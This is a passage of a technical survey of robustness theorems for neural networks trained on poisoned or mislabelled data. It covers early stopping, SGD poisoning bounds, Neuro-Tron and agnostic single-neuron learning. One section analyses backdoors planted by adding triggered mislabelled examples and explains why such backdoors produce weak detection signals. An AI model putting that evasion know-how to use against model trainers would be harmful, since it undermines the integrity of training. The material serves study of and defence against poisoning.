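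Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume the inputs have length 1 and fall into K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and the examples in each cluster share the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, with those of different classes at least g apart. In each cluster, the adversary may change up to a fraction ρ of the labels to those of other classes.

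If ρ is at most g/8, a network trained by gradient descent and stopped at the right time predicts the true label of every training example, and of every new input that is as close to a cluster centre as the training examples are. This holds with probability close to 1 over the starting weights. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the gap g is 2, so the adversary may change 25% of the labels in each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit is 1/36, or about 2.8%. The limit depends on g because the network first learns roughly the average label of each cluster. Changing a share ρ of the labels moves that average by at most 2ρ, and the correct class is still the nearest if the average moves by less than g/2. This reasoning alone would allow ρ up to g/4, twice the theorem's limit.

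The required width doesn't depend on the number of training examples. If the cluster centres are well separated, it is between order K² and order K⁴, or 100 to 10,000 units for ten clusters, ignoring constants. Training takes at most on the order of K steps. However, the clusters must be very tight, with each example within a distance of order g/K² from its centre, or about 0.02 for ten clusters and two classes.

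Li and colleagues also proved that the weights must move much further to fit the bad labels than to fit the clean ones. With K clusters, fitting the clean labels moves the weights a distance of order √K, or about 3 for ten clusters. If two examples are 0.02 apart and their labels differ by 2, fitting both labels requires the weights to move a distance of order 2/0.02 = 100. Penalizing the distance from the starting weights might therefore work as an alternative to early stopping.

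The limit on corruption applies to each cluster separately, which makes this adversary weaker than one with a budget for the whole dataset. Suppose 60,000 examples form 100 clusters of 600. An adversary who may change any 1% of the labels can relabel one entire cluster, and the network will learn the wrong label for it. The theorem also requires smooth hidden units, which excludes ReLU, and assumes that training computes each gradient on the full dataset rather than on a random sample.

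Li and colleagues ran their experiments with randomly corrupted labels rather than labels chosen by an adversary. They trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. After 200 passes through the data, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did worse on the true ones. With early stopping, its accuracy on the true labels of the training images stayed near 100% even with 50% corruption. On CIFAR-10, the losses of clean and corrupted examples were approximately separable when 30% of the data was corrupted, but overlapped at 50%.

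Li and colleagues tested the reasoning behind the theorem more directly. For 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars and a network with about 270,000 weights, they computed the singular values of the table of slopes, which determine how fast training fits different patterns of labels. Only 10 to 20 of them exceeded a tenth of the largest, so the network could learn few patterns quickly. The distribution was similar before and after training. This supports the theory's description of real images, but an adversary could choose labels that match one of the quickly learned patterns, which random corruption doesn't test.

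### Errors in the gradients of a convex loss

Wang and colleagues train with SGD and also allow changes to the inputs. They start with convex losses and treat any attack as an error in the gradients. At step t, the learner receives the gradient on a random example plus a vector ζ_t, which the adversary can choose freely up to a length B′. The learner keeps its weights within a distance D of zero and returns their average over all T steps. If the clean gradients have a root-mean-square length of at most G, a suitable step size gives

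expected excess risk ≤ 5D(G + B′)/(2√T) + 2D × (average length of ζ_t).

The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second depends only on the average size of the attack. The factor 2D comes from convexity, as in SEVER's excess-risk bound. The best weights are at most 2D away, so an error ζ_t can add at most 2D times its length.

For D = G = B′ = 1 and a million steps, the first term is 0.005. If the gradient errors have a total length of 1,000, the second term is 0.002. But if the adversary changes 1% of the gradients by the maximum amount, the second term is 0.02 however long training lasts. The harm from the attack therefore fades only if the attack's total size grows more slowly than the number of steps.

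This framework covers small changes to inputs because they cause small changes in the gradients. Suppose a linear classifier uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. If the weights and inputs have length at most 1, moving an input by 0.01 changes its gradient by at most 0.0125.

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can improve on the upper bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For example, suppose the loss is either 0.01w or −0.01w, for w between −1 and 1, and the adversary cancels the slope at every step. The learner then receives a gradient of zero in both cases. For any w it returns, at least one of the two losses is 0 or more, which is at least 0.01 above that loss's minimum of −0.01. The average gradient error is also 0.01.

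SEVER's adversary can insert examples with arbitrarily large gradients, so B′ would have no limit and this theorem wouldn't apply. Plain SGD can't remove such examples.

Wang and colleagues checked the convex theory with linear models on MNIST, using 500 to 60,000 training images and total corruption budgets from 50 to 500. The excess error fell with more data or less corruption. The pattern of this decline changed at a budget of about 250, close to √60,000 ≈ 245, which they connect to the scale in their theorem.

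### Three attacks on a two-layer network

For neural networks, Wang and colleagues assume that the data are separable by the fixed features of an infinitely wide network. The assumption lets every hidden unit move its weights in some direction v(z) of length at most 1, which depends only on the unit's starting weights z. For some choice of these directions and some margin γ > 0, almost every labelled example must satisfy

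y × average of v(z)·x ≥ γ,

where y is +1 or −1. The average is over all possible starting weights, and units that are off on x count as zero. For example, suppose a linear classifier with weights of length 1 separates the data with y(u·x) ≥ 0.2. If every unit moves in the direction u, half of them are on for any input, and γ is at least 0.1. Data that no linear classifier can separate may also satisfy the assumption. But if the same input sometimes appears with each label in clean data, the assumption fails.

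Ji and Telgarsky (2019) had used this margin to analyse training on clean data in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. Earlier theorems required a width that grew as a power of the number of examples, the inverse of the target error or the inverse of the failure probability. Ji and Telgarsky required a width that grew only as a power of the logarithms of these quantities, and their theorem holds for any greater width.

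Wang and colleagues limit the poisoning in three alternative ways. Each theorem bounds the test error averaged over all the networks SGD produces in one pass over n examples, so it doesn't separately bound the error of the last network. All inputs have length 1.

In the first regime, the adversary can move the inputs by a limited total distance S, and the labels stay correct. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width must satisfy

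1/γ⁸ ≤ m ≤ n/(γ⁴S²).

Wang and colleagues point out that such a width exists only if S is at most about γ²√n. For γ = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000, S can be at most 10, which is an average movement of 0.00001 per input. The width must be at least 10⁸, which is also the upper limit when S = 10. When S = 1, the upper limit rises to 10¹⁰.

The adversary can concentrate this budget on fewer inputs, but Wang and colleagues' theorem limits the movement of each input to about γ/√d, where d is the number of input features. They nonetheless describe the regime as allowing arbitrary poisoning of individual samples. For 784-pixel images, the limit is 0.1/28, or about 0.0036, so the adversary could move about 2,800 of the million images by the full amount.

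The second regime limits only how far the adversary may move each input, to about 1/√(md). Every input may move this far, so the total movement can grow in proportion to the dataset. With m = 10⁸ units and d = 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.0000036 per image, or 3.6 in total for a million images. For this network, the second regime allows a larger total than the first only when there are more than about 8 million examples.

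In the third regime, each label flips independently with probability β, so the adversary can't choose which labels to flip. Flips raise the expected loss most on confident correct predictions. With the logistic loss, an example with score z has an expected loss of ln(1 + e^(−z)) + βz. For z = 5 and β = 0.01, the flips raise the expected loss from 0.007 to 0.057. The proof therefore requires β to stay small as the scores grow.

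The table gives the limits and error bounds for γ = 0.1, a million 784-pixel images and 10⁸ units, without constants or logarithms.

| Attack | Limit on the attack | Bound on average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small total change to inputs | total 10, and 0.0036 per image | 10% |
| Small change to each input | 0.0000036 per image | 0.01% |
| Random label flips | 1% of labels | 10% |

At this scale, with a failure probability of 1%, the logarithms multiply the error bounds by about 52. The bound for the second regime is then about 0.5%, but the other two exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. With γ = 0.1, bringing those two below 100% takes about a hundred million examples, even if the remaining constants are 1. In the first regime, the logarithms also raise the minimum width to about 2 × 10¹⁰ and the largest permitted S to about 130.

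### Why the width has an upper limit

The lower limit on the width ensures that a finite network resembles the infinite one. With m random units, the average in the margin assumption typically differs from its infinite-width value by about 1/√m. If there are too few units, this error could eliminate the margin. Units must also rarely switch on or off during training.

The upper limit on the width m comes from the attack. In the proof for the first regime, moving an input by a small distance changes the loss by at most that distance times √(md), up to a constant. A wider network might therefore be more sensitive to its inputs, which would let the same poisoning do more harm. In the second regime, each movement is limited to 1/√(md), so if the largest movement is B, the width can't exceed about 1/(B²d).

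The third regime is less clear. The theorem limits β to order 1/(γ√n), apart from logarithms, regardless of the width. But Wang and colleagues comment that β must be at most of order 1/m, where m is the width, and conclude that all three regimes have an upper limit on the width. At 10⁸ units, a limit of 1/m would allow only one flipped label per hundred million examples, instead of one per hundred.

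The factor √(md) probably overestimates the sensitivity of a network near its starting weights. It applies when all the hidden units push the output in the same direction as the input changes. But the starting output weights are random signs, so most of these effects cancel and the typical sensitivity is about √(d/2), whatever the width. For 784 pixels and 10,000 units, the worst-case factor is 2,800 and the typical one is about 20. The upper limit on the width may therefore come from the proof technique. Wang and colleagues leave open the problem of proving that SGD fails on poisoned data when the network is too wide.

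Wang and colleagues did find a similar pattern in experiments with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. They trained networks of width 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On clean data, test accuracy rose steadily with width. On poisoned data, it rose, levelled off and then fell in all three regimes and on both datasets. They conclude that extremely wide networks are more susceptible to attack.

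The experiments don't confirm the limits in the theorems. The convolutional networks differ in architecture from the networks in the theorems, and Wang and colleagues say that the natural datasets don't satisfy the separability assumption. For γ = 0.1, even the widest network tested had only a thousandth of the theorem's minimum width. It's also unclear whether the fall in accuracy is specific to very wide networks or would also appear in other very large ones, such as very deep networks.

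### Backdoors in a kernel model

None of these theorems prevents an adversary from planting a backdoor by adding a new cluster of mislabelled examples. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses this attack in kernel ridge regression, which fits a linear model to a kernel's features with a penalty λ on large weights. He uses it as an exact model of wide networks. The adversary adds p nearly identical examples that contain the trigger and have the wrong label, and the analysis assumes that these examples dominate the prediction near the trigger. For a kernel in which every input has similarity 1 with itself, they change the prediction on a triggered input by

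(wrong label) × (similarity to the poisoned examples) × p/(nλ + p).

With n = 60,000 and λ = 0.001, nλ is 60. If the similarity is close to 1, 60 poisoned examples achieve half the maximum effect and 600 achieve 91% of it. Under the same formula, an attacker needs a constant share of the data if λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, but only a constant number of examples if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

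Li and colleagues limit how much of each cluster can be corrupted, which excludes this attack because the adversary corrupts the whole new cluster. Wang and colleagues consider random label flips and input attacks that keep the labels correct. Staying in the kernel regime therefore does not protect a network against backdoors in general.

Granziol also shows that such a backdoor can be hard to detect. A defender might look for a direction in which a small change to the input sharply changes the loss. For a common kernel in which similarity falls off with distance over a length scale ℓ, this signal is proportional to r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples. With ℓ = 1, reducing r from 1 to 0.1 raises the similarity from 0.61 to 0.995, which makes the attack more effective, yet the signal for the same change in the prediction falls by a factor of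 100. Linear models have no comparable regime in which an effective attack produces such a weak signal.

One defence is to penalize the sensitivity of the loss to the input. Granziol proves that, in the kernel model, a stronger penalty always makes the training data harder to fit. He also tested the penalty on 110-layer networks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it made the attacks less successful but always lowered test accuracy. Like Wang and colleagues' proof, the kernel analysis links robustness to input sensitivity, but it has no variable width, so it doesn't test their upper limit.

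### Whether these are finite networks

Wang and colleagues call their networks finite-width, and for attacks on inputs their theorem literally meets all three of Karmakar and colleagues' conditions. Li and colleagues' networks are finite too, but their training isn't stochastic. Karmakar and colleagues nevertheless cited this work in 2020 as an example of theory restricted to the kernel regime, where networks are "asymptotically large". That description is a little unfair, because the width in Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't have to grow with the dataset.

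The description applies more strongly to Wang and colleagues' theorem because of the width it requires. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a margin of γ = 0.1 requires a hidden layer of 10⁸ units, which has 78 billion weights for 784-pixel images. The minimum width falls to about 15,000 units at γ = 0.3, but users can't choose the margin of their data.

A more serious limitation of the 2019 and 2021 theorems is that the features hardly change during training. In ordinary networks the empirical kernel changes considerably early on, so a proof that relies on fixed features leaves out much of what those networks learn. Some later certificates rely on the same linear approximation. Other theorems don't require very wide networks, but they restrict the architecture or give weaker guarantees about the trained weights.

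## A finite network with one shared filter, 2020 to 2023

Karmakar and colleagues met their own three-condition challenge by restricting both the network and the data. All the hidden units in their network share one list of weights, so a wider network has no more trainable weights than a narrow one, and the theorem holds at any width. The theorem extends Karmakar and Mukherjee's *Provable Training of a ReLU Gate with an Iterative Non-Gradient Algorithm* (2020), which covers a single ReLU unit under the same kind of attack.

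### One list of weights for every unit

The network has k hidden units and averages their outputs:

f(x; w) = (1/k) × [σ(w·A₁x) + … + σ(w·A_kx)].

The function σ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed number α. When α = 0, this is the ordinary ReLU. Each A_i is a fixed matrix that turns the n inputs into r numbers, and training adjusts only the r weights in w.

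Convolutional networks with a single filter have this form. Suppose there are four inputs and the filter has two weights. The three matrices pick out the neighbouring pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₂, x₃) and (x₃, x₄), and the same two weights apply to each pair. If each of the three units had its own weight for every input, there would be twelve weights. The theorem allows any matrices whose average, Ā, meets a condition, even if they don't pick out neighbouring inputs.

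Sharing the weights removes one of the usual obstacles, because swapping two units no longer produces a different setting of w. Some choices of matrices still leave w ambiguous. If A₁ leaves the input unchanged and A₂ reverses its sign, a two-unit ReLU network outputs |w·x|/2, which is the same for w and −w. The average of these two matrices is zero, which the theorem's condition on Ā excludes.

The clean labels are realizable, with true weights w*. The adversary is the online one described earlier, which attacks an example x with probability q(x) and can then shift its label by up to θ, but can't change the input. Each label error may come from a different distribution, whereas many models of noisy labels assume a single one.

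### An update that ignores which units are on

For half the squared error, an SGD step on one example with received label v is

w_new = w + η(v − f(x; w)) × (1/k)[σ′(w·A₁x)A₁x + … + σ′(w·A_kx)A_kx].

The slope σ′ is 1 for a unit with a positive input and α for a unit with a negative one, so the last factor changes whenever a unit switches on or off. Karmakar and colleagues' algorithm, Neuro-Tron, replaces this factor with Mx, where M is a matrix fixed before training:

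w_new = w + η(v − f(x; w))Mx.

With a batch of examples, it averages the updates. The error v − f(x; w) is still nonlinear in w. This simplification of the gradient comes from a family of older algorithms that includes the perceptron of 1958.

This change prevents a ReLU unit from getting stuck when it outputs zero. In the earlier example, one poisoned label pushed a ReLU unit's weight from 1 to −3.8, after which clean examples with positive inputs had zero gradient. Neuro-Tron with M = 1 and η = 0.1 still updates the weight on such examples. For x = 2 and y = 2, the error is 2, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. After ten such examples, the weight reaches 0.2, the unit's output is positive again, and the weight continues towards 1.

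### Why the inputs must be symmetric

The theorem assumes that x and −x are equally likely. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this, but pixel values between 0 and 1 must first be transformed to have a symmetric distribution, and subtracting the average doesn't always achieve that.

Symmetry simplifies the average update. Take an input x for which z = w·x is positive, and pair it with −x. The leaky ReLU outputs z for x and −αz for −x. Multiplying each output by its own input and averaging over the pair gives

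½[zx + (−αz)(−x)] = ((1 + α)/2) × zx.

A linear model with slope (1 + α)/2 would give the same average. The same is true of every unit, so if C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, Neuro-Tron's average update on clean labels is

η × ((1 + α)/2) × M C Āᵀ(w* − w).

For one ReLU unit with uncorrelated inputs of variance one and M equal to the identity matrix, the average update is η(w* − w)/2, which always points straight at the true weights w*. The loss is still non-convex, but the average update is zero only at w*.

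Without symmetry, the true weights may not be identifiable. For example, if every input were positive, a ReLU unit with weight −1 and one with weight −2 would both output zero on all the data.

The assumption also removes much of what makes a network harder to train than a linear model. With symmetric inputs, linear regression on clean labels from a single ReLU unit converges to w*/2, so a learner could recover w* by fitting a linear model and doubling its weights. Neuro-Tron's advantage is that, on clean labels, its errors and updates shrink to zero as w approaches w*. The linear fit leaves an error of |w*·x|/2 on each example even with clean labels, so its estimate improves slowly with more data.

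### What the theorem promises

Besides symmetry, the theorem requires the average of ‖x‖⁴ to be finite, and three numbers to be positive:

- λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of ĀCMᵀ. It measures how strongly the average update pulls w towards w* in the direction where the pull is weakest.
- λ₂ is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector.
- λ₃ is the average over the units of the squared largest factor by which A_i can lengthen a vector.

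If nobody attacks the labels, Neuro-Tron gets within any chosen distance ε of w*, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps of order log(‖w₁ − w*‖²/(ε²δ)), where w₁ is the starting point. Under attack, the theorem uses the quantity

c = (1 + α)λ₁/(λ₂E[q(x)‖x‖]) − 1,

where E stands for the average over inputs. If c is positive, the attack limit θ, the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ are related by

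θ² = ε²δc.

If the adversary's limit is below this θ and ε²δ is smaller than the squared starting distance, the final weights are within ε of w* with probability at least 1 − δ. Equivalently, the guaranteed error is about θ/√(δc). The number of steps is again logarithmic.

The learner knows the matrices A_i, so it can set M = Ā, which makes λ₁ positive if the rows of Ā are linearly independent and the inputs vary in every direction. That isn't always the best choice. In the example with three neighbouring pairs and standard Gaussian inputs, M = Ā makes c positive only for attack probabilities below about 8%. Setting M = (ĀĀᵀ)⁻¹Ā, which evens out the pull in different directions, raises this limit to about 18%. (The proof also needs ĀCMᵀ to be symmetric, or λ₁ to be the smallest eigenvalue of its symmetric part. Both of these choices of M satisfy this when C is the identity matrix.)

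### How the proof works

The proof follows the squared distance D² = ‖w − w*‖² through a single step. Three things affect it.

The clean part of the labels pulls w towards w*. By the symmetry argument, this lowers D² on average by at least ηaD², where a = (1 + α)λ₁.

The distortions can push w away. An attacked example changes w by at most ηθ‖Mx‖, which can raise D² by at most 2ηθ‖Mx‖D. Averaged over examples and over the chance of attack, the increase is at most 2ηθBD, where B = λ₂E[q(x)‖x‖]. An adversary can choose distortions that keep this term from averaging to zero, as it would if they were mean-zero noise unrelated to the inputs.

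Finally, the squared length of the step raises D², but only by an amount proportional to η², so small steps keep this term under control. The term involves the fourth moment of x because the error v − f(x; w) can grow in proportion to ‖x‖ and the update multiplies it by Mx, so the squared update can grow like ‖x‖⁴.

The attack term contains D and the others contain D², which makes the recursion awkward. Since (θ − D)² can't be negative, 2θD is at most θ² + D², and the proof uses this to split the attack term into two parts:

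average new D² ≤ [1 − η(a − B)] × old D² + ηBθ² + terms in η².

If a is larger than B, the distance shrinks until the two effects balance. With small steps, the average of D² settles at no more than Bθ²/(a − B), which equals θ²/c.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability bound. A quantity that is never negative and has average ε²δ exceeds ε² with probability at most δ. Setting θ²/c = ε²δ gives the trade-off in the theorem. Markov's inequality is crude, and lowering δ from 10% to 1% makes the error bound about 3.2 times as large.

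The theorem also requires a step size that depends on the moments of the inputs and on the attack probability, so a learner would need estimates of both. For a single ReLU unit with ten standard Gaussian inputs, no attack and one example per step, the best permitted step size reduces the average of D² by at least 1/480 of its current value at each step. From a starting distance of 1, about 5,500 steps are enough to get within 0.01 with probability 90%.

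Larger batches allow larger steps, but in this example even an infinite batch improves the guaranteed reduction only from 1/480 to 1/400. The actual benefit could be much greater, because with an infinite batch the update is exactly η(w* − w)/2, so a single step with η = 2 would reach w*. The guarantee is weaker because the proof bounds the length of the average update by the average length of the updates, which ignores the parts that cancel.

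### One ReLU unit with ten inputs

The same unit gives a sense of how strong the guarantee is under attack. Set M to the identity matrix, and let the adversary attack each example with probability q = 0.1. Then λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and the average length of an input is about 3.08, so

c = 1/(0.1 × 3.08) − 1 ≈ 2.24.

For δ = 0.1, the guaranteed error is θ/√(0.1 × 2.24), or about 2.1θ. If the adversary can add at most θ = 0.5 to a label, the trained weights are within about 1.06 of the true ones with 90% probability. For an input of length 3, the prediction could be off by up to 6.3θ, or about 3.2.

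The constant c is positive only if q is below 1/3.08, or about 0.32. Close to that limit, the bound becomes very loose:

| Attack probability q | c | Theorem's bound on the weight error (δ = 0.1) | Largest lasting error with very small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 107 | 0.31θ | 0.005θ |
| 0.01 | 31 | 0.56θ | 0.016θ |
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 2.1θ | 0.16θ |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 11θ | 0.48θ |

The last column comes from a direct calculation for this unit. The adversary pushes the weights hardest in a direction u by adding θ to the label when u·x is positive and subtracting θ when it is negative. The average push is ηqθ times the average of |u·x|, which is about 0.8 for a standard Gaussian. The clean labels pull the weights back by η/2 times the distance, so the two balance at a distance of about 1.6qθ. Random fluctuations around this point are negligible when the steps are very small.

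The theorem's bound is therefore more than ten times too high in this example. Part of the gap comes from Markov's inequality, and part from measuring the push by the input's full length, 3.08, instead of its component along u. The second part grows with the number of input coordinates. A Gaussian input with 784 coordinates has a length of about 28, so c is positive only for q below about 0.036, although the average of |u·x| is still 0.8.

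Karmakar and colleagues also ask when the trained network predicts better than the worst distortion, with an average squared prediction error below θ². For the ten-input unit, their bound guarantees this only if q is below about 0.003. For Gaussian inputs of variance one, the general inequality in their proof bounds the average squared difference between two ReLU units by 10D². When x and −x are equally likely, that difference is at most D²/2, and using this sharper bound raises the limit on q to about 0.054.

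The target isn't demanding, though. At q = 0.003 the adversary distorts three labels in a thousand, so the received labels have an average squared error of at most 0.003θ². Guaranteeing that the network's error is below θ² still allows an error more than 300 times that of the labels it was trained on.

### Whether rescaling is a defence

Karmakar and colleagues suggest strengthening the guarantee by scaling up the inputs, which permits a higher attack probability, or by scaling up the outer weights, which multiply the outputs of the hidden units. In the ten-input example, increasing the outer weights from 1 to 4 raises c from 2.24 to about 12 and lowers the guaranteed error from 2.1θ to 0.91θ.

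But this comparison keeps θ fixed while the clean labels become four times as large, so the adversary is weaker relative to the signal. That could happen if an amplifier boosts a sensor's signal before the adversary can reach it. A learner who already has the corrupted labels can't get this benefit, because multiplying them by 4 also multiplies the distortions by 4. The guaranteed error is then 4 × 0.91θ, or about 3.7θ, which is worse than before even though the learner has only changed the units of the labels.

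Scaling the inputs has the same problem. If the inputs become four times as long and w* stays the same, the labels grow too. If the labels stay the same instead, the true weights must shrink to a quarter of their old size, so an error of 0.91θ in the new weights corresponds to 3.7θ in the old ones.

The bound depends on the choice of units because of the inequality 2θD ≤ θ² + D², which adds the square of a label's distortion to the square of a distance between weights. At q = 0.5, c is negative and the theorem doesn't apply directly. But if the learner multiplies the labels and the network's output by 3.08, c becomes 1, and the theorem gives an error of at most 9.8θ in the original units. At q = 1, a factor of 6.2 gives a bound of about 20θ. The limit of 0.32 therefore comes from the choice of units, and Karmakar and colleagues' claim to cover any attack probability is correct, although the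 bounds are large. At q = 0.1, the best choice of units lowers the bound only from 2.1θ to 1.95θ.

### An adversary that imitates another network

No learner can guarantee exact recovery against an adversary who attacks every label. The adversary can pick false weights w_adv and add f(x; w_adv) − f(x; w*) to each label. The learner then receives exactly the labels that a clean network with weights w_adv would have produced.

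Suppose a ReLU unit has the single weight w* = 1 and its inputs lie between −2 and 2. To make the learner find 1.5 instead, an adversary must add 0.5x to the label of every positive input x. The largest distortion is 1, so θ = 1 is enough. Any algorithm that recovers the true weight from clean data will return 1.5 on the altered labels.

For a ReLU unit with inputs of norm at most R, the adversary needs a limit of at most θ = R‖w_adv − w*‖, so it can cause an error of at least θ/R. The theorem's bound is also proportional to θ, which is why Karmakar and colleagues call the guarantee near-optimal in the worst case, up to a constant.

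That constant can be large. Suppose the ten inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 20, with q = 1 and δ = 0.1. Then c = 1, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 3.2θ, which is 63 times the 0.05θ error that the imitation attack causes. This factor grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so with 784 inputs and the best choice of units it is about 5,000.

The argument is weaker for lower attack probabilities. If the adversary attacks each example with probability below one half, most of the labels at any input are exactly right. For a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs, a learner with enough data and unlimited computing time could then find w* by searching for the weights that reproduce the most labels exactly. Exact recovery is therefore possible in principle at q = 0.1, whereas the theorem allows an error of 2.1θ. An efficient algorithm may not match an exhaustive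 search. Karmakar and colleagues leave open how the best trade-off depends on the attack probability.

### Simulations against SGD

Karmakar and colleagues compared Neuro-Tron with SGD on ReLU networks of ten units that share a filter of 25 weights. They drew the true weights at random, started training with every weight equal to 1, and used batches of 16 examples. The inputs came from four distributions:

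| Distribution of each input | Number of inputs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Gaussian, variance 9 | 50 | 0.00005 |
| Laplace, scale 2 | 50 | 0.00005 |

In one set of runs, they kept the attack probability at 0.5 and varied θ from 0 to 4. In another, they kept θ at 0.25 and varied the probability from 0.005 to 0.9. Without an attack, Neuro-Tron recovered the true weights to within about 10⁻¹⁴, which is close to the computer's rounding error. Its error grew with both θ and the attack probability. Across the simulations, Neuro-Tron converged faster than SGD and ended closer to the true weights.

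The theorem doesn't cover the Student's t inputs, because very large values are common enough in this distribution to make its fourth moment infinite. Neuro-Tron still outperformed SGD on these inputs and was about as accurate as with the others, so the moment condition may be stronger than necessary.

However, the attack in these simulations was mild. It added θ to the attacked labels in even-numbered positions of each batch and subtracted θ from those in odd-numbered positions, whatever the inputs were. These distortions are as likely to push the weights w in one direction as in the opposite one, so they have no effect on average, and the term 2ηθBD, which accounts for the adversary in the proof, is zero on average. The experiments therefore test the two methods against something close to random noise, and not against the more harmful attack that matches the sign of the distortion to the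 sign of u·x.

Karmakar and Mukherjee had used the same alternating attack on a single ReLU unit with 500 Gaussian inputs. The error again grew gradually with the attack's probability and size, and they concluded that the algorithm closely mimics SGD. They ran some of these tests at an attack probability of 0.5. For such inputs, the later theorem would require a probability below about 0.045 unless the units were changed.

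The speed comparison also needs some caution, because SGD might have done better if it had been tuned separately. Karmakar and colleagues list one learning rate for each set-up and say that they ran SGD similarly. Even if both methods used the same rate, their steps weren't necessarily comparable, because SGD multiplies the error by a factor that varies with the input and Neuro-Tron multiplies it by Mx. Karmakar and colleagues also do not prove that Neuro-Tron is more accurate than SGD.

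### Why the method stops at one filter

The proof is hard to extend to networks with several independent filters because it relies on a symmetry argument. For a network with two such filters, max(0, w·x) + max(0, u·x), and symmetric inputs, the average of the label times the input depends only on the sum w + u. An update built from such averages can't separate the two filters, because it has the same average at (w, u) as at (w + d, u − d) for any d, although these networks generally make different predictions. This is a serious restriction because ordinary networks have many filters in each layer. A fully connected layer with 100 inputs and ten units has 1,000 weights to learn, compared with 25 in the simulations.

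The theorem assumes realizable labels, but it can also be applied when the best network's errors on clean labels are bounded. If that network misses every clean label by at most 0.1, for example, the errors can be treated as distortions by an adversary who attacks with probability 1. The resulting bound is much weaker than one for rare attacks of the same size, and it doesn't cover unbounded errors, such as Gaussian noise.

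The assumption of clean inputs matters more. A distorted label affects the weights in proportion to ‖Mx‖, and the proof relies on the input distribution to keep ‖Mx‖ moderate. An adversary who could replace 1% of the inputs with vectors of length 1,000 would add 10 to the average of q(x)‖x‖, compared with 0.03 for attacks at the same rate on ordinary ten-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The adversary could also destroy the symmetry.

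Every step must also use fresh examples. The proof averages over an input that is independent of the current weights, but on a second pass through a fixed dataset the weights already depend on the examples and their distortions. The logarithmic number of steps makes this requirement practical when new data are easy to obtain, as in the case that needed 5,500 clean examples.

Karmakar and colleagues suggest extending the work to deeper networks, inputs with fewer finite moments, and adversaries who corrupt inputs or change labels in ways other than adding to them. For deeper networks, they propose building on Wang and colleagues' analysis of very wide networks, which would bring back the large widths that the shared filter avoids. Alternatively, they propose replacing stochastic training with ordinary gradient descent and building on a convergence analysis that doesn't need such widths. Neither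 would directly give a guarantee for SGD on a finite network of ordinary width, because Neuro-Tron's proof depends on replacing the gradient with an update whose average is linear in the weights.

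## Finite networks trained by SGD on adversarial labels, 2020 to 2026

Other theorists kept gradient descent or SGD but stopped assuming realizable labels, and so no longer aimed to recover the true weights. Instead, a learner succeeds if its error is close to OPT, the smallest error that any model in a comparison class achieves on the corrupted distribution. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning because it assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs.

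### An adversary who relabels the distribution

Suppose a linear rule classifies all the clean data correctly, and an adversary flips the label of each input x with a probability η(x) that it chooses. If these probabilities average 1%, OPT for linear rules is at most 1%. The adversary can flip every label in a region containing 1% of the data and none elsewhere. Some weaker noise models rule this out by keeping η(x) below one half everywhere, so that the correct label is always the more likely one.

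The theorems bound the error on the relabelled distribution, which also bounds the error on clean labels. If the adversary flips 1% of the labels and a learner has 5% error on the relabelled distribution, the learner disagrees with the clean labels on at most 6% of inputs.

In regression, the agnostic adversary may change every label, and its budget is the average squared change. Karmakar and colleagues' attacker, who changes a label by at most θ with probability q, uses at most qθ² of this budget. But their attacker can respond to examples the learner has already drawn, while the agnostic adversary must choose the corrupted distribution before training starts.

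### A single unit

*Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) studies one unit σ(w·x) trained on the squared loss. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and uses the whole training set at every step, so it isn't stochastic. Inputs and labels must be bounded, and the trained unit is compared with all units whose weight vector has length at most 1.

If σ is strictly increasing, as the leaky ReLU is, gradient descent reaches a loss of at most C × OPT plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The constant C is 12(L/γ)³ + 2, where L is the largest slope of σ and γ is the smallest slope over the relevant range. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 on negative inputs, C is 98. With slope 0.1, C is 12,002, so the bound is useful only when OPT is tiny.

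For the ordinary ReLU, the bound is of order √OPT, and the inputs must also be spread out near the origin in every pair of directions. The result differs because the gradient multiplies each example's error by the slope of σ at that example, so the proof controls only a slope-weighted difference between the trained unit and the best one. A ReLU unit has slope zero wherever its output is zero, so this weighted difference can vanish while the unweighted difference is large. Frei and colleagues say they don't know whether √OPT reflects a real limit of gradient descent on a ReLU or a weakness of their analysis.

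Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, obtained a constant multiple of OPT for the ReLU with a different algorithm. They minimize a convex loss whose gradient is

E[max(0, w·x)x] − E[yx].

A step against this gradient is the same as Neuro-Tron's update for one unit, averaged over the data, with M equal to the identity matrix. The algorithm dates from 2011, but the proof that it tolerates arbitrary labels was new. The proof applies when the inputs are uncorrelated, have variance one and follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian.

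For Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, a short calculation gives the constant. The average of max(0, w·x)x is w/2, so the convex loss is lowest at w = 2E[yx]. Let v be the best unit's weights. Then

w − v = 2E[(y − max(0, v·x))x],

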